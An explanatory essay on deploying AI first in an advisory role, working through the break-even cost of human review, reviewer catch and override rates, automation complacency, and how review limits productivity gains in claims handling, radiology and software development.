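# Deploying AI as an adviser first: human review, trial periods and the cost of delay

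## How staged deployment works, and when a human check pays for itself

Staged deployment gives an AI system authority in steps. The system starts in an advisory role, in which it recommends or drafts and a person decides. Later, if the results are good enough, the organisation moves it to autonomous use, in which its output takes effect without prior approval. For example, an insurer might have software propose a payment for each claim and clerks approve it, then after some months let the software pay routine claims alone. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and software firms also use versions of staged deployment.

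Much of staged deployment depends on the human check, a person's review of an output before it takes effect or soon after. The check stops some errors, but it takes staff time and delays any gains from autonomous use, a loss called delay cost. Factories faced the same problem decades ago when they decided how many parts to inspect, and their calculations apply to AI with few changes.

### The usual stages

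Staged deployment usually begins in shadow mode. The AI makes decisions on real cases, and the organisation records them and compares them with human decisions but does not use them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long guide to systems that learn by trial and error, places shadow mode after tests on stored data and in simulators, and before a limited release. Full deployment comes only after the team has tested its monitoring and its means of switching back. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design for software that drafts reports on medical scans, hides the output even from the radiologists during shadow mode, so that a hospital can test the whole process without influencing anyone's care. Many of the problems at this stage are mundane. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, predicts that shadow mode will reveal missing data,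 fragile links between programs and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed.

Shadow mode cannot show whether staff will read the advice closely or approve it without checking, because nobody acts on the output. This becomes clear only once staff receive the advice and must approve, correct or reject each item.

Once errors have become rare, an organisation may reduce the check to a sampling audit, in which the AI's decisions take effect and a person reviews a share of them afterwards. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a model from factory inspection, H. F. Dodge's plan for goods coming off a production belt. The inspector checks every unit until a set number in a row have been free of defects, then checks only a fraction, and goes back to checking everything at the first defect. Unlike factory inspection, the audit reviews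 decisions that have already taken effect, so it protects later cases more than the one under review. Autonomous use also doesn't eliminate the cost of review. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts audits of automated decisions as part of the human workload, along with the cases that people still decide.

In the final stage, the AI acts alone on most cases and escalates low-confidence ones to a person. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for sending a case to a reviewer, which is to do so if the expected loss from an AI error on that case exceeds the cost of review. If reviewers are scarce, they should start with the cases where review is expected to save the most, so each further case saves no more than the one before it.

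All this depends on whether the AI's stated confidence predicts its errors. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial document work through four AI models and estimated how much of the output a person would still have to inspect to keep the remaining errors at 1%. With tools that stated no confidence, a reviewer would have to inspect everything, having no basis for skipping anything. Tools that cited their sources and stated a confidence reduced the share to 49%, although in 3 of 20 configurations the errors on new cases exceeded the tolerance. On summaries of long filings, the confidence signal was nearly worthless, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that a system will hand over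 unusual cases by itself, since it may lack any mechanism for doing so.

The organisation has to set a condition for each step before it sees the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) permits automatic processing only if the highest plausible error rate, given the test data, is below a ceiling fixed before anyone sees the test errors. The system must meet this condition for every kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount or an outgoing payment read as income. A system that fails can still work alongside a human reviewer. The organisation can also move a system back a step. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that keep computer services running, would return an agent to shadow mode if its unsupported actions increase or the coverage of its monitoring data changes.

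### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision. A customer-service employee who reads every AI-drafted reply before sending it is in the loop. With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. A programmer who lets a coding agent edit files and run tests, and stops it when something looks wrong, is on the loop.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study in which Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, including its coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often. This looks more like a change in how they supervised the agent than a loss of interest, though it doesn't establish that the interruptions caught the errors that step-by-step approval would have caught.

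*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an agent that finds gaps in a company's data and can start the jobs that fill them. The company may let it recommend repairs that people then carry out, or let it act under a supervisor who watches, approves the consequential steps and can reverse them. The agent is capable of running the whole workflow alone, but the company doesn't allow this because a bad repair job can corrupt other data downstream. How much authority an AI should have therefore depends on the harm its errors could do and the chance of undoing them, as well as on its abilities.

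### The case for long trials and the case for an early switch

People who favour long trials point out that systems fail in ways that nobody sees in a demonstration. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of task, model and set-up. Of these, 57 managed a fully correct run on a single case, which is what a steering committee sees. Only 32 met a stricter bar that included 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats and, where the task allowed the test, the same answer to the same input every time. One model was right on 93% of items overall but only 32% when reconciling account balances. The stricter bar is Ahuja's own and most of the tasks used synthetic documents, so the exact proportions deserve little weight, but the gap is large. A person who approves each output can correct such errors, but once the system acts without approval, they lead to repeated wrong payments until somebody notices.

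The argument against review is that each month of it withholds benefits. Claimants wait for a clerk to check decisions, and the clerk can't do other work in that time. The reviewer may also add little. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum on constitutional law, discusses whether human intervention in automated decisions corrects anything or is largely symbolic. The EDPS gives the example of police in Durham, England, who made the final custody decisions but frequently followed the score from a risk-assessment tool. It also cites a warning from legal scholars about hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed". If the reviewer merely agrees with the system, the organisation is effectively using it autonomously while still paying the reviewer's salary.

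The EDPS still wants effective human oversight, with reviewers who have the time, information and authority to disagree. Its later checklist (EDPS, 2026) accepts lighter checks where the risk to people is low.

An AI that only advises already delivers part of its benefit, so delaying its autonomy forfeits only the rest. Ahuja points out that a tool is worth using even if people review everything, as long as checking an output takes much less work than producing it, but not if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* and reject the idea that more autonomy is always progress. They hypothesise that a mismatch between an AI's authority and the safeguards around it produces either danger or needless friction, and leave this for others to test. The hypothesis sounds right,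 but an insurer needs numbers to tell which of the two problems it has.

### The break-even rule

Take a single AI output. Let e be the AI's error rate and L the loss from one error, so that without a check the expected loss is e·L. A reviewer finds and corrects a share s of the errors, the catch rate, and thereby saves e·s·L. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. The AI is right in the remaining 1 − e of cases, and in a share f of those the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong one. Each such wrongful override loses M. Finally, let c be the cost of one review, waiting included. The check pays for itself while

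e·s·L − (1 − e)·f·M > c

and solving for e gives the break-even error rate, the rate at which the check costs as much as it saves:

e = (c + f·M) / (s·L + f·M)

In an invented example, an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims a month, and each error costs $400. Reviewers catch 70% of the errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, at $100 each. A review costs $4, so if every claim is reviewed, the reviews alone cost $40,000 a month.

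| AI error rate | Errors that reviewers correct | Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | Saving per claim, before the $4 review | Monthly result after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 210 | 97 | $7.43 | +$34,300 |
| 2% | 140 | 98 | $4.62 | +$6,200 |
| 1% | 70 | 99 | $1.81 | −$21,900 |

The check is worth keeping only if the error rate is above about 1.8%. If errors fall to 1% and the insurer keeps the check for another six months, it loses about $131,000. At that rate, the reviewers also correct errors in 70 claims but introduce errors into 99, although the errors they introduce cost less than the ones they correct.

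An earlier form of this rule appears in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan* (Chernoff and Ray, 1965), which assumes an inspector who never errs. That assumption removes the overrides and sets s to 1, so break-even is c/L. If the factory knows its defect rate, the best plan is to inspect everything when the rate is above break-even and nothing when it is below. In the claims example, a perfect reviewer would lower break-even from 1.8% to 1%. With a weaker reviewer, the check stops paying for itself sooner as the AI improves.

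Even when errors are rare, a check can save money if a missed error is expensive enough. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two examples from W. Edwards Deming, an American quality-control statistician. A television maker tested every incoming circuit for $0.30, while a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have broken even at a defect rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 0.015%, so the company wasted almost $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In a department store, a check cost $0.25 and a missed mistake cost $500, so checking would break even at one mistake in 2,000 transactions. The actual rate was one in 1,000, which made checking every transaction cheaper than checking none.

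Often L is the uncertain quantity, and then it helps to work out how large L must be for the check to pay. With errors at 1%, the insurer's check would pay if one error cost more than about $713, so a manager who suspects that a wrongly refused claim ends in court has reason to keep the check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) does a similar calculation for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4, an older AI model, on a task that the experiment's designers had chosen to be beyond its abilities. Consultants with the model and some training in its use finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but they were right 60% of the time, against 84.5% for consultants without it. The time saved was worth having only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. Doing the whole task by hand took less time than that, but a client who has acted on bad advice will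 usually have lost more than those 47 minutes are worth.

Reviewing only the doubtful claims can also be better than reviewing all or none of them, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose, still in the invented example, that the AI can flag 1,000 doubtful claims with an error rate of 6%, while the other 9,000 have a rate of about 0.4%. The overall rate is still 1%. Reviewing everything loses $21,900 a month, but reviewing only the flagged claims gains nearly $11,900. This is the reason for escalating doubtful claims to a person, and the gain depends on how accurately the AI flags them.

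### What the rule leaves out

The insurer in the example knows that its AI gets 1% of claims wrong. A real insurer does not know this error rate, e, at the start, and a mistaken belief about it can itself do damage. *Counting the Bandages* also describes trials in which AI reviewers checked AI drafts. When the reviewers knew the drafter's true error rate, they almost always checked either everything or nothing, and switched near the break-even rate. When 30% of the material was wrong but the instructions put the figure at 3%, a reviewer checked less and let more errors through. These reviewers were language models, so the result applies to clerks only by analogy, but a clerk who believes that the software is nearly perfect has the same reason to skim.

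The catch rate can also fall, because supervisors tend to pay less attention to a machine that is nearly always right. This is known as automation complacency. If the insurer's reviewers go from catching 70% of errors to catching 50%, the break-even error rate rises to about 2.5%, and the check that earned $6,200 a month at an error rate of 2% now loses $9,800. The sensible response may be to improve the reviewing rather than drop the check, since the AI is no more accurate than before.

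The rule also treats a review only as a way to fix the case at hand, although each review also provides evidence about the error rate. Chernoff and Ray show that when the defect rate is unknown, the choice between continuing and stopping inspection depends on how many defects the inspector has found so far. Deming's version presupposes knowledge of the defect rate. Papadakis, an industrial inspection specialist, points out that it assumes continuous monitoring of the production process and no batches from periods when the process was out of control. In several of the factories he studied, the process never became good enough to end full inspection. In SPC for Excel's account, the buyer keeps inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable, even when the cost calculation favours no inspection.

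Some checking can therefore be worth its cost to the insurer even when the error rate is below the break-even point of 1.8%. Without it, a software update or a new type of claim could push errors back above that level and nobody would know. An audit of 200 claims a month would cost $800 instead of $40,000. At an error rate of 1%, those claims would include about two wrong decisions, and the auditor might miss one.

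## What human review costs in time and output

In the claims example, most of the $4 the insurer pays for each review covers a clerk's time. That time also limits how much faster the insurer can handle claims, however fast its software becomes.

Let h be the share of the original working time that stays with a person, and suppose that AI does the rest k times faster. The whole job then runs

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

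times faster. Say a clerk used to spend ten minutes on a claim, two of them on a final read-through, so that h is 20%. If software does the other eight minutes of work ten times faster, the claim takes 2.8 minutes and the job runs about 3.6 times faster. Software that is a hundred times faster raises this to 4.8, and no software can raise it above 5, because the clerk's two minutes remain. Shortening the read-through helps more. If it took one minute, software that is only ten times faster would give a speed-up of 5.6. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs of which only a part can run in parallel.

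The formula assumes that the human part takes as long as it did before. It can take longer with AI, because a clerk who receives a payment amount from software has to reconstruct how it was calculated, which she would already know if she had worked it out herself. A claim may also wait two days in a queue for a two-minute review, and the queue grows if the software produces drafts faster than the clerks can read them.

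### Review and rework on professional tasks

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI measured how long it takes to review AI output on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had based on their own jobs. For a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess an AI model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempt in about four and a half minutes, making it 90 times faster than the expert and 474 times cheaper.

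Somebody still has to read the result and, if it isn't good enough, do the task by hand. Let w be the share of tasks on which graders preferred the AI's work to a human professional's. The expected time is then

M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the model's time, R the time for review and H the time an expert needs for the whole task. For GPT-5, with w at 39%, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes. The expert saves 44 minutes out of 404, a speed-up of 1.12.

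| Model | Graders preferred its work | Raw speed-up | Speed-up after review and rework | Raw cost ratio | Cost ratio after review and rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest of the four, yet an expert who tried it first would have finished later than one who worked alone. At these review times, trying a model first saves time only if it wins on more than about 28% of tasks. An expert who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough does somewhat better, with a speed-up of 1.39 and a cost ratio of 1.63.

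GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models presumably produce acceptable work more often. If a model won on 80% of the tasks and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be about 2.1. Even a model that always won would raise it only to 3.6, because experts would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. Most of any further gain would have to come from shorter reviews.

The calculation is too strict in one way, because it makes the expert redo everything that failed to beat the human version. A second group of experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts and most often rated them acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and if experts had redone only those, GPT-5's speed-up would have been about 2.2. But the calculation leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, and about 3% of the losing attempts were rated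 catastrophic. It also assumes that the expert recognises bad work on reading it.

### A company that doubled its code

GDPval deals with single tasks, but reviewers in a company have to keep up with a continuous flow of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that its engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Developers took up the AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use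 of AI had not changed.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing trends that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that developers produced about 1.5 times as much as before once their AI use reached its April 2026 level. They are more confident in the direction of this effect than in its size, because nobody assigned the tools at random and other statistical methods give smaller effects.

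The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number with a written human comment therefore grew about 1.7-fold, much closer to the growth in reviewers than to the growth in pull requests. AI review bots covered much of the difference, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

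Review also became slower. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among merged changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth originally took more than 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall figure recovered, but only because the company let more changes skip human review.

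None of this did visible damage. The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew by a factor of 1.4 per developer, while pull requests overall grew by a factor of 1.8, so reverts did not become a larger share. Soon after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

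In the formula, the company got past its ceiling by reducing h. Either the reviews it gave up had been catching few errors, or the errors they would have caught haven't surfaced yet, and the merge and revert rates can't show which. The company is also unusually well suited to AI because it had many new projects and no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, so other companies should expect a smaller increase in output.

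### From writing code to releasing software

After a code change is merged, more work remains before people can install the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured these later stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately.

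Across all the tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) but only 30% more releases. Developers using agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code, but made only 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Some of the rise may be because developers tend to try new tools when they are busy. When Demirer and colleagues made the same comparison for Docker, a tool without AI, they found a lasting increase of 23% in commits, far below the effect of the agents.

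To explain the shrinkage, they model software development as a chain of stages. Each stage's output depends on what arrives from the previous stage and on the work done at the stage itself, and AI output counts only up to the amount a person has reviewed. The result depends chiefly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, extra code is of little use without extra human effort. They estimate it at 0.25 by fitting the model to the autocomplete results.

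With the model's fitted values, an unlimited supply of code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59% if people at that stage worked no more than before. After all five later stages, releases would rise by only about 9%. Agents have done better than this, probably because they also help with commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, so the 9% is an illustration, not a forecast. But it explains why faster code-writing alone has done so little for releases.

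### When the slowest task limits everything

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call the tasks that hold back the rest weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that, task by task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The gains from automation therefore come mainly from moving work to machines, which improve faster than people. But output still depends on the tasks that people keep. Demirer and colleagues cite Jones's result that if tasks that account for a share s of spending become fully automatic, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). If s is 80%, output can rise at most fivefold, the same ceiling as for the clerk with the two-minute read-through. If s is 2%, even a free and unlimited supply of what those tasks produce raises total output by only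 about 2%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

Forecasts of how quickly AI will raise output differ. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), one projection in Jones and Tonetti's paper has output just 4% higher by 2040. In their fastest scenario, annual growth rises to 13% by that year. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to reach the remaining tasks sooner. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

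Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce input across the economy. In their theory, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating work, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They say people first adopted chatbots, image generators and short code suggestions because they could judge the output in seconds. As agents take on longer tasks, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies then have a reason to use the work without verifying it, since they keep the savings while others bear much of the risk. The supply of competent checkers may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and companies automate those jobs first.

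Review differs from the tasks in the growth models, which people keep doing until machines can do them. A company can skip a review at any time, because the output already exists when the review begins. The company in He and colleagues' study did roughly this with a third of its pull requests, and had AI bots look at most of its code. So a shortage of reviewers may lead to unread output more than to slower output.

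The rest of the argument is theory, and its assumptions about cost are debatable. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about Catalini's work, claims that biology fixes the time that checking takes, which seems too strong. In Ahuja's tests, people had less to inspect when tools cited their sources and gave a confidence level, and Catalini and colleagues themselves recommend investing in ways to observe what agents do. Production also costs money. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month within nine months, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Even $856 a month is small next to an engineer's salary.

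### How much of the gap comes from review

Review by colleagues can't explain most of the difference between 741% more code and 20% more releases. Colleagues normally review a change only after the developer has opened a pull request, and by that point the increase had already fallen to 65%. Part of the extra code was probably padding, since agents tend to write at greater length. Part of the drop may also come from developers reading the agent's work as they go, a form of human review that a manager can't remove by changing the approval rules. Only the fall from 65% to 20% comes after formal review starts, and testing, packaging and deciding what to ship also happen in that period.

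Other data support the same conclusion. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised output by only 3.6%. They measure output in online code contributions, so releases don't explain the gap.

Demand also limits what faster review can achieve. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before coding agents to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have time to discover them. In either case, approving code changes faster would not bring the additional apps an audience.

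New code also has to fit with old code. In repositories (project folders) created since 2022, developers studied by He and colleagues produced 44% more pull requests after adopting AI. In older repositories, the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also use more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

The organisation itself can also cause delay. The average adopter's output took about nine months of use to double, which suggests that people were still learning and rearranging their work, though the models also improved over that period. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames workflows designed before AI and recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software.

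The insurer's cost of delay should include only the additional claims it could settle, or settle sooner, if clerks stopped approving them. Autonomous use will not recover time lost because customers are slow to send their documents or because the payment system runs once a week.

### Letting AI check AI

A company can also keep human review but reduce the time it takes by having another AI flag suspicious passages or approve the simplest cases. Experience with scientific papers suggests that AI reviews have some value. At AAAI-26, an AI conference that tried out AI-written reviews, 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful and 20.2% did not, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and judged 81.8% of the points raised only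 by AI reviewers to be correct.

AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms as each other. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second human would. In the AAAI survey, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. Catalini and colleagues worry that when a checker has the same blind spots as the author, its approval creates false confidence. The peer-review results don't test this directly, because people wrote the papers, but the overlap among AI reviewers makes it plausible that an AI checker would also share errors with an AI author.

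In the claims example, suppose the AI gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, which makes 200 errors, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all of them, 20 remain. But if half of the errors come from a mistake both systems make, such as misreading the same policy clause, the second AI passes all 100 of those and misses 10 of the others, so 110 remain. A manager who tests the second AI by planting ordinary errors in the files would measure a catch rate of 90% and expect 20 errors to remain.

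The second AI could still be a good purchase. If it costs 40 cents a review and spoils correct decisions as often as the clerks do, it earns the insurer about $22,000 a month, compared with $6,200 for the clerks' check at the same error rate. But the 100 shared errors affect customers with the same clause every month, and could end in a lawsuit that costs far more than $400 a claim. Clerks who see only the claims on which the two systems disagree will never come across these errors. To find them, a clerk also has to read some of the claims on which both systems agree.

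## What human reviewers catch and what they make worse

The clerks in the claims example catch 70% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct decisions. Both figures are assumptions, and the case for human review depends on them. If real clerks introduced more errors than they corrected, the insurer would get more claims right by letting the AI decide alone.

### Measuring the two rates

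To measure the catch rate s, an experimenter gives reviewers outputs with known errors and counts how many they correct. To measure the rate of wrongful overrides f, she gives them outputs that she knows to be right and counts how many they change. If the AI is wrong in a share e of cases, the share of final decisions that are right is

(1 − e)(1 − f) + e·s

A reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if e·s is greater than (1 − e)·f, where e is the AI's error rate, s is the share of its errors she corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs she spoils. At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer who corrects half the errors lowers accuracy if she spoils more than about 2.6% of the correct outputs. At 1%, the limit is about 0.5%. The limit falls because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

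Many tests measure only s. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The remaining seven were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An insurance clerk reading a tidy summary of a claim could easily miss an omission too. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence would have scored very well.

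The catch rate also depends on how much time the reviewer has. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer that could look up one line of a draft in the source documents caught 32% of the planted errors. With three lookups it caught 48%, and with nine, enough for every line, it caught all of them. An insurer that cuts review time therefore can't assume that s will stay at 70%.

### A person with AI against the AI alone

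Experiments with human reviewers mostly report overall accuracy, which shows the net effect of s and f but not each rate separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the paper compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combined systems.

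On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, though it beat people working alone by 0.64. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Combining the two lowered performance in tasks that required a choice between fixed options, such as whether to approve a claim. It seemed to improve performance in tasks that involved creating something, but there were only 34 results of that kind and the gain could be due to chance.

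Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. So for every 100 reviews, the participants replaced four more correct AI answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with correct ones. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%. To gain 17 points over the AI, the participants must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors in every 100 photographs, or 63%. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so a manager could not have decided from its error rate alone whether to add a reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

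Most of the AI in those experiments predates current language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to find and read newer experiments with generative AI. The update covers 420 papers and found much the same result. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone, and excluding the outliers among them reduces the shortfall to 0.20. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this comparison was exploratory. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in the data are probably old by now.

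These averages give good reason to doubt that adding a person automatically makes an AI safer, but they are a poor estimate of what a particular check is worth. Results varied greatly between experiments, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks. A clerk who has handled storm damage for ten years may know far more about it than a volunteer knows about fake hotel reviews. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the claims example, a missed error costs four times as much as a wrongful override, so clerks can lower accuracy and still save money.

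### Why reviewers waste good advice

People who see both a case and an AI's prediction often do worse than the AI alone, even though they have more information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw an AI's predictions for some readings, the patient's clinical history for some, both for some, and neither for the rest. The researchers scored the answers against the averaged judgement of five chest specialists.

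The AI, which had only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its prediction reduced the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. The AI helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and made them less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did make the radiologists more accurate.

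Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes, which they describe with a formula for how a radiologist updates her estimate:

log(final odds) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds from her own reading)

An ideal reasoner would give full weight to her own reading and to whatever the AI's evidence added to it. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

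Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a disease at 40%, which is odds of 0.67 (the numbers here are invented). If the AI's prediction were independent of her opinion, it would multiply the odds by 4. But both have reacted to the same shadow, so the prediction should multiply the odds by only 1.2, which gives 44%. If she mistakes it for an independent opinion and gives it half weight, she multiplies the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and arrives at 57%. If her threshold for recommending treatment is 50%, the AI's advice leads her to recommend it when she shouldn't. If she had only underweighted the AI, her estimate would have moved in the right direction but not far enough, so any change in her decision would have been an improvement.

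Assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI can be better than combining them. When the AI is confident, adding a radiologist takes time and may make the decision less accurate. When the AI is uncertain, its prediction can mislead a radiologist who would have done better without it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that, under the best arrangement, most patients would be assessed either by the AI alone or by a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. They also estimate that many more patients should go to radiologists with AI if the radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly. Their AI model dates from 2019, and a newer one would change how patients are assigned.

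Other experiments, including *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), have also found that people give AI too little weight, but the reason is in dispute. The radiology results pointed to too little confidence in the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky had online participants judge whether statements were true or false. They found that participants responded to the AI about as much as they should but trusted their own judgement too much. If that holds for claims clerks, they would need to see how often their own overrides turn out to be wrong, as well as how accurate the software is.

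Reviewers' behaviour can also change with practice, which a short experiment will miss. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or started looking less carefully. The stable death rate is evidence against severe harm, but it is too coarse a measure to detect a modest fall in the catch rate.

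### Better AI, less effort

Reviewers may have good reason to check less carefully when the AI is better. In an experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. Some had no AI. The others had AI that was perfect, good or less good, and knew which. The recruiters judged candidates only on mathematical ability, for which Dell'Acqua had real test scores. Those with better AI were less accurate than those with worse AI. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better.

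Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Careful reading guarantees a correct decision but takes effort, which subtracts C from that value, so she reads carefully only if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C. If C is 0.1 and the AI has an 80% chance of being right on every application, she reads them all carefully and gets every decision right. If that chance rises to 92%, she follows the AI and gets 92% right. The better AI therefore makes the final decisions worse, and they recover only as its accuracy approaches 100%.

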